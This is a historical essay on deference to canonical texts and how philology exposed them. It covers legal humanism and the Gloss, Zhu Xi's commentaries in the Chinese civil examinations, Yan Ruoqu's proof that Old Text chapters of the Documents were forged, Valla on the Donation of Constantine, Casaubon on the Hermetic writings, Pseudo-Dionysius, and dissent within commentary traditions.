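Alciato taught at the French university of Bourges from 1529 to 1533, and Bourges became the centre of the new historical method. Lawyers called this method *mos gallicus*, the French style of teaching. According to *Legal Humanism*, the older method of Bartolus and Baldus, known as *mos italicus* or the Italian style, remained dominant in Italy.

The national labels are misleading. Printers kept selling Bartolus's works in France and Germany until the end of the century. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law lists Alberico Gentili, an Italian who taught abroad, among the humanists, but he published a defence of the Italian method in 1582.

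Practising lawyers had a good case for that method. A merchant who draws up a contract needs to know how a court will read it, and later discoveries about what Ulpian meant don't help him. Giovanni Rossi argues that the medieval jurists reasoned by shared methods, which made their conclusions predictable. They also had to answer questions that no Roman had considered and that better knowledge of ancient Rome would not have decided. In his treatise on coats of arms, which Valla found ridiculous, Bartolus considered whether a German pilgrim who finds an Italian in Rome bearing the same arms can make him stop. He compared arms with names, which two people may share, and thought that the German had no reasonable complaint. He also held that courts should protect a swordsmith's mark and a papermaker's watermark.

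However, the Gloss did not remain the final authority, which weakens the argument from predictability. Commentators wrote on the Gloss, and others wrote on the commentators. Guido Rossi describes how later authors backed a claim with a huge list of earlier writers, whether or not those writers supported it. Lawyers had returned to something like the Law of Citations, but with no limit on the number of authorities and no equivalent of Papinian, whose opinion had broken ties. An advocate could therefore often find a respectable list of authorities for either side.

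Even so, reverence for Accursius does not fully explain why courts ignored the humanists. A judge could accept everything Budé and Alciato had shown about the original meaning of some Roman texts and still apply the established rule. The lecturers who kept teaching the old readings as the meaning of the texts had a weaker excuse, at least once the corrections were in print.

New legislation eventually ended the courts' reliance on the Gloss, which historical criticism had not done. Wallinga (2011), in *The Common History of European Legal Scholarship*, follows the study of Justinian's law from the late twelfth century to the national codes that governments began to draft some six centuries later. Once a country had its own code, its judges no longer needed the Digest or the Gloss to decide a case. In parts of Germany this happened only in 1900.

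## Zhu Xi's commentaries in the Chinese civil examinations

In China, the examinations for government office gave the commentaries of Zhu Xi and his school similar authority over educated people. From 1313 until 1905, with some interruptions, candidates had to follow these commentaries when explaining the classics. Few became officials without writing as though they agreed, whatever they privately believed.

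Zhu Xi, who died in 1200, wanted students to begin with four short texts, the Four Books. The *Analects* collects sayings of Confucius, and the *Mencius* records the conversations of a later follower. The *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean* were chapters from an old collection on ritual. Earlier students had concentrated on the Five Classics, which are longer and harder: the *Change*, the *Documents*, the *Poetry*, the *Rites* and the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. Zhu Xi wrote commentaries on the Four Books that tied them to his own philosophy. He held that everything has a principle, *li*, which makes it what it is and sets how it ought to be, and that everything consists of a physical stuff, *qi*. He thought that in most people the *qi* is cloudy and obscures the good principle they were born with, so a person has to study the principles of things and restrain selfish desires.

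In the 1190s the government condemned Zhu Xi's school as "false learning", so its teachings, like Aristotle's at Paris, were banned before they were required. Elman (2011), in *Early Modern or Late Imperial Philology?*, writes that Chinese advisers persuaded the Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty to adopt the school's interpretations for the examinations. The Ming dynasty kept them, and in 1415 its scholars completed three official compendia of the school's notes, on the Four Books, the Five Classics and moral philosophy, for students throughout the empire.

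### The essay and the odds of passing

The most important test was the "eight-legged essay". The examiner set a quotation from the Four Books. The candidate stated its theme in two opening sentences, then developed it in pairs of paragraphs that matched each other in length and grammar. He wrote as if Confucius or Mencius were speaking, so he could not mention anything that had happened after their time, including the later history of the text.

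From 1793, candidates in the first session wrote on three quotations from the Four Books and composed a poem. In the second session they wrote on one quotation from each of the Five Classics, and in the third they answered five policy questions. Examiners tended to give all five essays on the Classics the same mark, and the essays on the Four Books still decided the top places. The historian Qian Daxin complained that after four centuries, essays already existed on every quotation an examiner could choose. Printers sold these essays, and candidates could study them without reading the Four Books.

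In the late 1750s the emperor limited passes in the provincial examination to one candidate in 20 in populous provinces, one in 15 in medium-sized ones and one in 10 in small or border provinces, according to Elman's *Classicism, Politics, and Kinship* (1990). The examination normally took place every three years. At a pass rate of one in 20, a man who sat it ten times would have about a 40% chance of ever passing, assuming the same chance each time, and would have spent 27 years practising the approved reading. He then had to pass again in the capital to earn the highest degree, and by the late eighteenth century it was not unusual to wait ten years for a post after that.

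### Wang Yangming and the *Great Learning*

Some men who passed these examinations rejected what they had studied for them. Wang Yangming, who earned the highest degree in 1499, became the leading critic of Zhu Xi's philosophy. *Liu Tsung-chou (1578-1645) and His Reconstruction of Ming Neo-Confucianism* (Pan, 2004) credits Wang and the earlier philosopher Chen Xianzhang with a revolutionary challenge to Zhu Xi's dominance among scholars.

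Part of the dispute was over the text of the *Great Learning*, which says moral self-cultivation begins with the "investigation of things" but doesn't explain the phrase. Zhu Xi concluded that the explanation had been lost. He rearranged the text and added a short chapter of his own, which says a student should keep examining the principles of things until he suddenly understands them all. In 1518 Wang published the older version from the *Book of Rites* and argued that nothing was missing. He took the phrase to mean correcting one's own thoughts and conduct. In a letter two years later, he wrote that if he examined a statement in his own mind and found it wrong, he would not dare call it right, even if Confucius had made it.

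The Ming court gave Wang Yangming a place in the temple of Confucius in 1584 but kept Zhu Xi's edition for the examinations. A scholar could therefore teach Wang's reading in an academy while preparing his sons to give Zhu Xi's in the examinations.

### Yan Ruoqu and the *Documents*

The dispute about the *Great Learning* was partly philosophical, and neither side could settle it by comparing texts. A dispute about the *Documents*, by contrast, depended on when certain chapters were written.

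The *Documents* contains speeches and decrees attributed to ancient kings. After the Qin dynasty burned copies in the third century BC, the scholar Fu Sheng taught the chapters he had saved, 28 by the usual count. They became known as the New Text chapters because his students wrote them in the script of their own day. Someone later found another copy, in an older script, in a wall of Confucius's former home. It had 16 additional chapters and went to Kong Anguo, a descendant of Confucius, but the additional chapters were later lost. In the early fourth century AD, Mei Ze presented the court with 25 "Old Text" chapters, along with a preface and commentary in Kong Anguo's name. These chapters became part of the official classic.

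In the twelfth century, Wu Yu and Zhu Xi both noticed that the Old Text chapters were much easier to read than the others, although their script was supposed to be older. According to Schierhorn (2023), in *Zwischen Gelehrsamkeit und Wissenschaft*, Zhu Xi attributed the difference to how Fu Sheng and Kong Anguo had read the text, or to the style of particular kinds of document. Candidates studied the *Documents* with a commentary by his pupil Cai Shen, which marked the chapters that the New Text lacked, so they could see which chapters to be suspicious of.

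Yan Ruoqu (1636–1704) came from a rich family of salt merchants and had only moderate success in the examinations. He worked on the problem for most of his life. He belonged to a movement called evidential scholarship, whose members tried to establish what the classics originally said by comparing texts, scripts and ancient pronunciation.

Yan's simplest argument was that Han dynasty records gave the Old Text 16 additional chapters, while Mei Ze's version had 25. He also showed that other members of Kong Anguo's family had presented the chapters to the Han court, not Kong himself, as the preface claimed. The commentary attributed to Kong mentions the commandery of Jincheng, which the government created in 81 BC, but a history finished some years before that date already reports his early death.

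Quotations gave Yan a stronger argument. The *Zuo Tradition*, a chronicle centuries older than Mei Ze, often quotes the *Documents*, and Yan found that every quotation from a lost part of the work appeared somewhere in the 25 chapters. By the traditional count, 69 of the original hundred chapters had not come down through Fu Sheng. Yan asked how the chronicle's writer could have known which 25 of them would reappear. If the chronicle had contained only ten quotations from the 69 chapters, each from a chapter picked at random, the chance that all ten would come from these 25 is (25/69)¹⁰, or about 1 in 26,000. Real writers have favourite chapters, so the true odds would be less extreme, but the pattern is easy to explain if a forger built the chapters out of quotations. Yan also found that some quotations in Han dynasty books, including books by people who had used the genuine Old Text, were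 missing from Mei Ze's version or appeared there in a very different form.

The forger seems to have misunderstood some of his material. One lost chapter was titled "Lü ao". The word *ao* usually means a kind of hound, but the Han scholars Ma Rong and Zheng Xuan, who Yan believed had studied the real chapter, explained that here it stood for a similar-sounding word meaning a tribal chief. In the received chapter, the people of Lü send the king some hounds. Yan argued that the forger had found the title in a list and guessed what it meant.

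The forger also missed rhymes, because Chinese pronunciation had changed. The philosophical book *Mozi* quotes a rhymed passage from the *Documents*, but its lines are scattered over three of the received chapters, some in the wrong order.

Some of Yan's arguments were weaker. The New Text places a king's speech before a battle "at the Shang suburb, the field of Mu", which Yan took to be one place. An Old Text chapter has the army form up in the suburb and meet the enemy on the field the next day. Yan thought this proved that the forger had split one place into two. Schierhorn finds the argument weak, and an army can form up in one place and fight in another. Yan's argument also assumes that the New Text chapter is a reliable record of the battle. Yan believed that the New Text chapters came from the ancient dynasties they describe, but modern scholars date some of them much later.

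### The human mind and the mind of the Way

Sixteen characters in one of the 25 forged chapters, the "Counsels of Yu the Great", mattered more to Zhu Xi's school than everything else in those chapters. In them, the sage-king Shun tells his successor Yu that the human mind is in danger and the mind of the Way is faint, and that he should be discerning and single-minded and hold faithfully to the middle. Zhu Xi quoted these words in the preface to his commentary on the *Doctrine of the Mean* as a teaching passed from sage to sage. He interpreted them as expressing his own contrast between moral principle and bodily desires.

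Yan traced the passage to two older books. The statement about the two minds appears in the *Xunzi*, a philosophical work of the third century BC, which attributes it to a "Classic of the Way". The Ming scholar Mei Zhuo had already suspected this source, but Yan found a copy of Mei's book only after a long search. Yan then checked whether "Classic of the Way" was just another name for the *Documents*. He collected all the *Xunzi*'s quotations from the *Documents* and found that the *Xunzi* always introduces them under the *Documents*' own name. The advice to hold to the middle comes from the *Analects*, where it is one of four rhyming lines. In the "Counsels", 13, 4 and 9 sentences separate these lines, and the rhyme is lost.

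One critic urged Yan to follow the example of Zhu Xi, who had doubted the Old Text but still explained this passage with great care. Yan answered with a line from the *Xunzi*, to the effect that doubting what is doubtful is also a kind of good faith. He said he attacked the forgery because he believed in the true classic.

His colleague Mao Qiling wrote a book defending the chapters. Huang Zongxi, one of the most respected scholars of the time, at first said that the sages' teaching lay in its meaning and principles, so problems with the wording could not invalidate a flawless principle. He later accepted Yan's evidence about the chapter and wrote a preface to Yan's book.

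### Why the forged chapters stayed

In the 1690s, officials unsuccessfully asked the throne to remove the chapters from the examinations. Yan's book circulated only in manuscript until 1745, four decades after his death. Hui Dong, a scholar in Suzhou, wrote that he first saw it in 1743, when he was well into his own study of the chapters, and that much of it agreed with his findings. If Hui's account is accurate, he and Yan reached similar results independently.

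In 1750 officials tried again to remove the Old Text chapters. Zhuang Cunyu, who had come second in the palace examination of 1745 and become a secretary to the emperor, opposed them. He had once agreed with Yan, and had taught his son and another young relative the New Text and Old Text chapters separately. But he thought that removing the Old Text chapters would cast doubt on all the classics and weaken the state that rested on them. He also said that the passage on the two minds would lose its classical authority, as would a minister's advice to Shun that a ruler should risk breaking the rules rather than execute an innocent person.

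Like the lawyers' case for the Accursian Gloss, Zhuang's argument rests on people's dependence on the text, whatever its origin. It does not refute Yan's argument about the date. A principle that protects the innocent may belong in the law even if a forger wrote it down, but the government could have kept the principle while telling candidates the truth about the chapter's origin.

The court could change the syllabus when it had a political reason. In 1792 Ji Yun, a senior official, asked it to drop Hu Anguo's twelfth-century commentary on the *Annals*. The commentary attacked northern barbarians, and the ruling Manchus were a northern people whom Chinese writers had called barbarians. The emperor agreed immediately. Sun Xingyan's proposal to add Han dynasty commentaries to the syllabus, which offered the emperor no such advantage, failed.

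Meanwhile, scholars had largely accepted that the chapters were forged and begun to argue about their value. Stumm (2020), in *Conceptualizing authorship in late imperial Chinese philology*, shows that they used Yan's findings to defend the chapters. They reasoned that if the forger had pieced the chapters together from ancient books, some of them since lost, he had also preserved ancient sentences. Lu Wenchao declared in the title of an essay that the forged chapters "Cannot Be Discarded". Zhang Xuecheng thought the forger had worked much like a modern editor and went wrong only in joining his fragments into a continuous text. Both arguments give historians a reason to study the chapters, but they don't justify examiners presenting them as the words of ancient kings.

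This case fits the first two conditions of the three-part test for blaming authority well. Evidence against the chapters had been available since the twelfth century, but people set it aside because the text was sacred and Zhu Xi had relied on it. The case fits the third condition only in part. Scholars accepted the evidence as their respect for Zhu Xi's school declined, but the examinations still enforced the old text, even though some of the officials who ran them knew it was false. By then, the error persisted mainly because of rewards and state policy rather than belief.

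### What philology could not refute

Yan proved that Shun had not spoken the words about the two minds. The claim that people have a moral mind, and that their desires endanger it, could still be true even though its most famous source was a forgery. But anyone who had believed it because the sage-kings taught it now needed a different argument, and Zhu Xi's school lost its best evidence that its doctrine went back to the sage-kings.

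Dai Zhen (1723–1777) took philology further into philosophy. He wrote that the classics lead to the Way and that words make the classics clear, so a student must start with the language. In a study of the terms used in the *Mencius*, he argued that *li* (principle) originally meant the pattern or texture in things, such as the grain in jade, and that Zhu Xi's school, under Buddhist and Daoist influence, had turned it into something separate that Heaven places in the mind. Dai also objected to setting principle against desire, because he considered food and affection part of a good life and thought that principle consists in satisfying such desires fairly. He warned that powerful people who mistook their own opinions for principle could condemn the weak with a clear conscience, and that nobody would pity their victims.

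Dai's claims need different kinds of evidence. Old texts can show that Zhu Xi was wrong about the historical question of what *li* meant to Mencius. Whether morality requires people to suppress their desires is a philosophical question, and Zhu Xi might have been right about it even if he misread Mencius. The best evidence for Dai's warning about powerful people would come from courts and families. Dai failed the metropolitan examination repeatedly, and received the highest degree in 1775 only by the emperor's special favour.

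### How much evidential scholarship changed

Elman argues that scholars like Yan and Dai moved elite learning from abstract philosophy to facts that others could check. They wanted to restore the classics, he says, but their methods weakened the canon more than they intended. He also describes them as a specialised academic community with its own academies and patrons.

Schierhorn accepts that Yan's arguments rest on evidence others can follow, but she doubts that he was doing modern science. She points out that personal networks exist in many parts of society and do not by themselves make a discipline. Yan depended on friends for access to books and had to copy another critic's manuscript by hand. He lost interest in a chapter once he had classed it as forged, but treated the genuine chapters as a final standard of truth. On her reading, Yan corrected the contents of the canon but still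 accepted its authority.

Schierhorn seems right about Yan's aims. Elman's account is more convincing on Yan's method, because Hui Dong could reach similar conclusions and later scholars could use Yan's evidence against his verdict. But the examinations changed much less than scholarship did, as Elman's account of the rejected reforms shows.

In 1905, when Yan's proof had been in print for 160 years, the government abolished the examinations, mainly because it wanted modern schools after a series of military defeats.

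New evidence appeared a century later. Smugglers had taken a hoard of ancient bamboo strips to Hong Kong. According to ChinaFile's *A Revolutionary Discovery in China*, universities and museums there hesitated to buy them because they doubted the strips' authenticity and the ethics of buying looted goods. In 2008 an anonymous graduate of Tsinghua University bought the strips and sent them to Beijing. Radiocarbon tests dated them to about 300 BC. A volume of studies and translations, *《清华大学藏战国竹简》研究与英译1*, describes the debate about the Old Text chapters as conclusively resolved. That overstates what the strips add, since philologists had already made a very strong case and nobody recorded where the strips came from.

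The strips allow a test that Yan could not make. One of the manuscripts corresponds to "Both Had a Singular Virtue", a chapter in Mei Ze's version, but its text is almost entirely different. Yan had accused the forger of adding to this chapter a line of the rhymed passage from the *Mozi*, and the manuscript does not contain that line.

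## How scholars exposed forged and misdated texts

Yan Ruoqu dated the forged chapters of the *Documents* by their words, place names and quotations. European scholars used similar methods on the Donation of Constantine, a decree that supposedly gave the popes western Europe; the Hermetic books, attributed to an Egyptian sage who had supposedly lived in the time of Moses; and the works of Pseudo-Dionysius, a theologian who claimed to be a convert of St Paul. People had deferred to these texts partly because they thought the texts were older than they were.

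### Tests for a text's date

A text that uses a word coined in 700 cannot have been written in 300, however many older words it contains, because later authors can use old words too. The text must also be later than the founding of any town it mentions, the creation of any office it names, and the writing of any book it borrows from. It can be no later than the first quotation from it. Because a copyist may have changed a single word, philologists look for several clues that point to the same period.

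Borrowing is useful evidence only if a scholar can tell who copied whom. Scholars can often tell because the shared passage is a necessary step in the original author's argument but looks like an extract in the copier's.

A writer's failure to mention a text is usually weak evidence that it did not yet exist, since most writers never mention most books. The evidence is much stronger when the writer would have had access to the text and an obvious reason to use it.

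Shared copying errors show how manuscripts are related. If a scribe has one chance in a thousand of skipping a particular line, two scribes working independently will both skip it about once in a million times. Two manuscripts that lack the same line therefore probably descend from one that lacked it, unless the line was unusually easy to skip. Antonio Agustín used this method on the Digest, and it also works on misprints that modern authors copy from each other's references. Scholars can also compare manuscripts to separate a forger's mistakes from those of later scribes.

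### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is an eighth-century forgery presented as a decree that the emperor Constantine issued a few days after Pope Sylvester I baptised him and cured his leprosy. It gives the popes the imperial robes, the Lateran palace, Rome, Italy and the western provinces, as well as authority over all other bishops. It spread through collections of church law, and at least ten popes cited it.

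Critics of the Donation usually argued that an emperor had no right to give away his empire, without questioning the document's age. EBSCO mentions only one known accusation of forgery before the fifteenth century, by the emperor Otto III in 1001. In 1433 Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, reported that he had searched the old histories and found no trace of the gift. According to New Advent, he called the document a *dictamen apocryphum*, an apocryphal composition.

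Lorenzo Valla, the critic of Bartolus and Accursius, wrote a whole book against it in 1440. Christopher Coleman edited and translated it as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla's best arguments need little Latin:

- The decree ranks the pope above the bishop of Constantinople, but later says that Constantine intends to build a city there and name it after himself. Valla pointed out that nobody had yet founded, named or even planned Constantinople.
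- The decree reports that Constantine placed the signed page on St Peter's body. A document cannot record what someone did with it after finishing it.
- The version in church law names its source as the *Acts of Sylvester*, a popular legend. Valla had seen a great many copies, and almost every cathedral read it aloud on Sylvester's feast day, but it did not contain the decree.
- Valla owned coins of Constantine and many later emperors. If the popes had ruled Rome, they should have issued coins too, but nobody had ever seen one from that period.

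Valla also attacked the document's language. The emperor consults his "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Valla had never seen given to a Roman. The forger wrote *decernimus quod uti debeant* for "we decree that they should use", where good Latin has *decernimus ut utantur*. Valla said that uneducated people of his own day still made this mistake.

Coleman's notes show that Valla made many mistakes. He mocked Constantine for giving the pope *concubitores*, or bedfellows, but better manuscripts have a word for guards. He trusted a letter from an earlier pope that was as obvious a forgery as the Donation. He also missed one of the best arguments that the Donation was forged. The decree is dated by the joint consulship of Constantine and Gallicanus, who never held the office together. Valla remarked only that it would be strange if both had been consul for the fourth time.

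Valla's contempt for medieval Latin also stopped him from asking when the forger had lived. Writers in eighth-century Rome called high officials satraps and used *seu*, which in classical Latin means "or", to mean "and", but Valla took both usages as signs of the forger's stupidity. In 1889 and 1890 the German historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst used such details to trace the document to the pope's own writing office, most probably under Paul I (757–767).

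Valla expected his opponents to reply that many popes had believed in the Donation. He answered that the popes had profited from it, and that they also believed many other fables that gained them nothing. He then asked how anyone could know whether these great men would have kept their opinion "had they heard what you hear". This is a good reply to anyone who defers to past authorities. If the popes had never considered Valla's evidence, their belief was no reason to dismiss it.

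Emperors had their own reasons for accepting the Donation of Constantine. Valla says that Pope Eugenius IV would not crown Sigismund emperor until Sigismund confirmed it, which meant acknowledging that Rome belonged to the pope.

Valla was not neutral. He worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting for Naples while Eugenius obstructed him, and Coleman sees the treatise as part of Alfonso's campaign. Renna (2014), in *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40*, argues that Valla also hoped to draw the German ruler Frederick III into Italian affairs. This is harder to establish, since the treatise never mentions Frederick. Renna adds that some scholars think few people still took the Donation very seriously by 1440. If Valla was right about Sigismund, however, the pope still found it useful. Valla's motives matter little to his best arguments, because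 readers could check those arguments against books they already had.

The treatise circulated only in manuscript for 77 years. Ulrich von Hutten, a German knight and critic of Rome, printed it in an edition dated 1517, with an introduction addressed to Pope Leo X. Martin Luther read it and wrote in a 1520 letter, quoted by First Things, that he could scarcely doubt the pope was Antichrist. In the same decade, Raphael's assistants painted Constantine making the gift on a wall of the Vatican.

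The Reformation gave the argument a much larger audience but gave Catholics a reason to resist it. *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* notes that Agostino Steuco published a defence of the Donation in 1547 and that the Protestant reformer John Calvin answered it. Cardinal Cesare Baronius, the leading Catholic historian, acknowledged in the 1590s that the document was forged. According to a note by Edward Gibbon in the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, however, Baronius blamed the Greeks for the forgery and supposed that Constantine had offered Rome to Sylvester, who refused.

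### The Hermetic writings

Baronius's history also led to the exposure of the Hermetic writings. These are Greek treatises on God, the mind and the universe that readers attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Baronius listed Hermes among the pagans who had foretold Christ. Isaac Casaubon, a Protestant scholar, attacked this claim in 1614 in a long book on Baronius's errors.

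The Florentine philosopher Marsilio Ficino had translated most of the treatises into Latin in 1463, after his patron Cosimo de' Medici told him to put Plato aside and translate Hermes first. A floor panel of the 1480s in Siena cathedral calls Hermes a contemporary of Moses. The books owed their authority mainly to this early date. An Egyptian who wrote much the same things as Plato and St John, many centuries before either, seemed to confirm both independently. If he had lived after them, the agreement might show only that he had read them.

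Casaubon found that the treatises used philosophical and theological terms unknown in Greek before about the time of Christ. The treatises also echoed Plato and the Bible, and one mentioned Phidias, a sculptor of the fifth century BC. Early Greek writers who discussed Egypt never referred to them.

Defenders could reply that a late translator had put old Egyptian books into the Greek of the time. Casaubon had some evidence against this, because the author explains *kosmos*, "universe", by its likeness to a Greek verb meaning "to adorn", and an Egyptian original could not have contained that wordplay. But a translator might have added it. In 1678 the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth made the fairer objection that Casaubon had treated a collection of separate treatises as a single book. The mention of Phidias, for example, shows only that the treatise containing it was late.

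Modern scholars date all the treatises to roughly AD 100–300, so Casaubon was right about their age. He was probably wrong to think that Christians had forged them, since most scholars now attribute them to pagans in Egypt who wrote in Greek.

Many readers went on treating Hermes as ancient. The English physician Robert Fludd still did so after 1614, and the preface to an English translation of 1650 placed Hermes some centuries before Moses. In the 1650s Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit in Rome, still relied on Hermes to interpret hieroglyphs. Casaubon had put his argument in a Latin attack on a church history, where people interested in Egypt might never have found it.

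### The works of Dionysius the Areopagite

In the Acts of the Apostles, St Paul converts Dionysius, a member of the Areopagus council in Athens. About five centuries later, someone wrote four treatises and ten letters in Dionysius's name. The writer combined Christianity with Neoplatonism, a late form of Plato's philosophy, and argued that human language can never properly describe God.

The name of Dionysius the Areopagite gave these works "almost apostolic authority", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudo-Dionysius the Areopagite*. Thomas Aquinas cited them about 1,700 times. In the 1120s Peter Abelard, then a monk at Saint-Denis near Paris, found a passage in Bede that conflicted with his abbey's belief that the Areopagite was its patron saint. The other monks were so angry that he fled.

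Doubts about the works arose soon after they were written. At a debate in 532, opponents of an earlier church council quoted Dionysius in their support. Hypatius, the bishop of Ephesus, asked why famous theologians who would have found these books useful had never cited them. By the ninth century critics had also noticed that Dionysius quotes a letter that Ignatius of Antioch wrote in the early second century, when a convert of Paul would probably have been dead. Valla renewed the doubts in 1457. In 1501 the English scholar William Grocyn began a course of lectures in London. According to Erasmus, he opened by denouncing the doubters, but a few weeks later told his audience that he now agreed with them.

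The decisive evidence came in 1895, when Hugo Koch and Josef Stiglmayr, working separately, showed that Dionysius had taken his discussion of evil from a treatise on the subject by Proclus, a pagan philosopher who died in 485. Proclus argued that evil has no independent existence and is only a by-product, or *parhypostasis*, that appears when things fail to reach their proper goal. In *How Evil Happens to Be*, Rohstock reports Carlos Steel's judgement that Dionysius added little of his own.

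Orthodox Christian Theology's *The Authenticity of the Dionysian Corpus* (2023) argues that Proclus quoted Dionysius without naming him, because some of the same wording appears in both. A lost source that both men used would explain the shared wording equally well. Dionysius also gives a condensed version, in a chapter about goodness, of a view of evil that Proclus reached by arguing against earlier Neoplatonists, which suggests that Dionysius was the borrower. If Proclus was the borrower, a pagan in Athens relied heavily on a Christian book that no Christian is known to have mentioned for more than four hundred years.

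The author also knew a form of church service, including the recital of the Creed, that was current in the late fifth century, and Severus of Antioch first clearly cited him between 518 and 528. He therefore probably wrote within a few decades of Proclus's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against calling him a forger in the modern sense, because ancient writers often adopted the voice of an older figure. He may not have meant to deceive his readers, but they took the name literally.

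### How long acceptance took

| Text | First known doubt | Proof | General acceptance | Doubt to proof | Proof to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | 1001 | 1440 (printed 1517) | 1590s | 439 years | about 150 years |
| Hermetic writings | 1560s | 1614 | about 1700 | about 50 years | about 85 years |
| Dionysius | 532 | 1895 | about 1910 | 1,363 years | about 15 years |

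The dates of acceptance are approximate, and different groups changed their minds at different times. Many Protestants had rejected Dionysius the Areopagite's authorship by the seventeenth century, while Catholic scholars often defended it much longer.

The delay in exposing Dionysius partly meets the three-part test for blaming authority. Hypatius's objection was available from the start, and later theologians set it aside in favor of a writer they revered. But the evidence from Proclus was hard to obtain. His treatise on evil survives in full only in a medieval Latin translation, which few people had access to until a French scholar printed it in 1820.

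### Questioning the author instead of the doctrine

Philology can change the minds of people who intend to go on deferring to authority, because it can discredit a text without challenging the authority it is attributed to. Valla only had to show that Constantine had not written the decree attributed to him, which even an admirer of Constantine could accept. He did not need a theory of how popes and emperors should share power, whereas Harvey had to explain where the blood went and Kepler had to find a better curve than a circle. Similarly, someone who trusts a book because they believe a pupil of St Paul wrote it has a good reason to stop trusting it once they learn that someone else did.

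Scholars can date a text by its language without making new observations of nature. Valla and Casaubon worked mostly from books that other scholars could read, but they needed many other texts of known date to tell how Latin and Greek had changed. A community that preserved only its canonical texts would have nothing to compare them with.

Philology does little to correct errors in genuine works. Galen did write, wrongly, that humans have a net of blood vessels under the brain, and better manuscripts could only confirm that he wrote it.

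A false date does not make a text's claims false. In 1453 the future Pope Pius II wrote, in a tract he did not publish, that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery but that the popes owed their lands to Charlemagne. Lorenzo Valla wanted the pope to give up all political power, so he had to argue separately that misrule would have cancelled even a genuine grant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudo-Dionysius the Areopagite (fl. 500 C.E.)*, Dionysius has kept his standing as a thinker even though his claimed identity was false.

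Suspicion can also go too far. Jean Hardouin (1646–1729), a French Jesuit, was a respected editor of Pliny the Elder and an expert on ancient coins. He came to believe that fourteenth-century conspirators had forged almost all the literature thought to be older. He spared a few authors, including Pliny, but also rejected most ancient coins, inscriptions and works of art, which left very little evidence of known date that could have proved him wrong.

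Even a sensible critic will find something odd in a genuine document. If each test wrongly raises suspicion about one genuine text in 20, a scholar who applies 20 independent tests to a genuine text has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Before treating an oddity as evidence against a document, the critic has to know how often it appears in genuine ones.

Hardouin could have learned this from a dispute that had ended a few years earlier. In 1675 another Jesuit, Daniel Papebroch, cast doubt on many of the oldest charters in French monasteries. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which compared the handwriting, seals, dating and set phrases of many charters so that readers could see what was normal in each period. Papebroch wrote to Mabillon and admitted that he had been wrong.

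## New ideas inside the commentary traditions

Scholars who taught a canonical text often wrote a commentary that explained it passage by passage or question by question. Over the past century, historians who read more of these commentaries have found a good deal of disagreement in them. Earlier historians had tended to assume that commentators had few ideas of their own, because they spent their careers on somebody else's book.

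In Latin Europe, much of this work began with Pierre Duhem, who drew attention to the natural philosophy of the Paris master Jean Buridan. Duhem saw Buridan's theory of moving bodies as an important step towards Newton's law of inertia (Toth 2010, *The Concept and Role of Experimentum in John Buridan's Physics Commentary*). Edward Grant and others debated that claim for decades. Charles Lohr catalogued the commentaries on Aristotle, and Charles Schmitt found their authors so varied that he preferred the plural "Aristotelianisms", as Lines recounts in *Aristotelianism in the Renaissance*.

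Historians of the Islamic world had an even bleaker story to revise. In Connelly's (2019) summary, from a review of *The Oxford Handbook of Islamic Philosophy*, the story was that the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) attacked Aristotelian philosophy, a narrow orthodoxy took over, and rational inquiry ended. Khaled El-Rouayheb, who co-edited the handbook, has traced original work in logic and theology into the seventeenth century. George Saliba made a similar case from astronomy, since the Maragha astronomers worked long after al-Ghazali.

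### What the number of commentaries proves

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Aristotelianism in the Renaissance*, Richard Blum counted 6,653 Latin commentaries on Aristotle from 1500 to 1650 in the incomplete first version of Lohr's catalogue. That is about 44 a year, compared with seven or eight a year in the fifteenth century, for which Lohr listed about 750.

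These figures show that scholars stayed interested in Aristotle while Copernicus, Galileo and Descartes were at work, but not whether the commentators agreed with him. The number of universities was growing, and each needed people to explain Aristotle's books. Printed commentaries were also more likely to survive than handwritten ones. Most of these works have gone unstudied since the Renaissance, and a historian who has read fifty of them has read less than 1%.

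The Italian philosopher Agostino Nifo, who died in 1538, praised Aristotle for treating the parts of philosophy one at a time, starting from what is familiar and writing concisely. The Lutheran reformer Philipp Melanchthon also praised his method. Neither man said that universities should teach Aristotle because his doctrines were true. A teacher could choose a textbook for such reasons while thinking it wrong on many points. Lines reports that professors explained Aristotle's view and then added newer ones.

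Some readers did defer, however. In the fourteenth century the poet Petrarch accused contemporaries of following Aristotle blindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Aristotelianism in the Renaissance* records that around 1600 the German professor Bartholomaeus Keckermann still complained of "bad Peripatetics" who cared only about what Aristotle had said.

Historians know even less about the Arabic commentaries. Avicenna, a Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, largely replaced Aristotle as the author on whom later Muslim philosophers wrote commentaries. In History of Philosophy's interview *Robert Wisnovsky on Commentary Culture*, Wisnovsky estimates that 800 or 900 philosophical commentaries survive from Avicenna's time onwards. Editors have published only 10 to 15% of these, and have probably favoured the more interesting ones, so it is too early to say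 how original the typical commentator was.

### How a commentary can carry dissent

Commentators could disagree with a text in the course of their ordinary work. Wisnovsky describes commentators who corrected copying mistakes and explained hard words, but also replaced faulty premises and sometimes theories. Their criticism could become part of the canon. Scribes first wrote a commentary in the margins of the original text. Once students relied on it, scribes moved it into the main block and left the margins for comments on the commentary.

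The most discreet method was to present a new theory as what the master had meant. John Philoponus, who taught in Alexandria in the sixth century, did this with Aristotle's theory of light. Aristotle had described light as the state in which air or water is actually transparent. Philoponus objected that this could not explain why sunlight warms things. He therefore took *energeia*, Aristotle's word for the state, to mean an activity, which could produce heat.

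A commentator could also side with an older master against a newer one. The Syrian physician Ibn al-Nafis regularly refuted Avicenna but generally upheld the sayings of Hippocrates, as Fancy (2017) notes in *Womb Heat versus Sperm Heat*. A commentator who instead raised a doubt and left it unanswered contradicted nobody, but his students still learned the objection.

In Latin universities, a master writing a "question" asked whether something was so, set out arguments on both sides, and then gave his own answer. Even a master who agreed with Aristotle had to write down arguments against him, so students learned the objections along with the doctrine.

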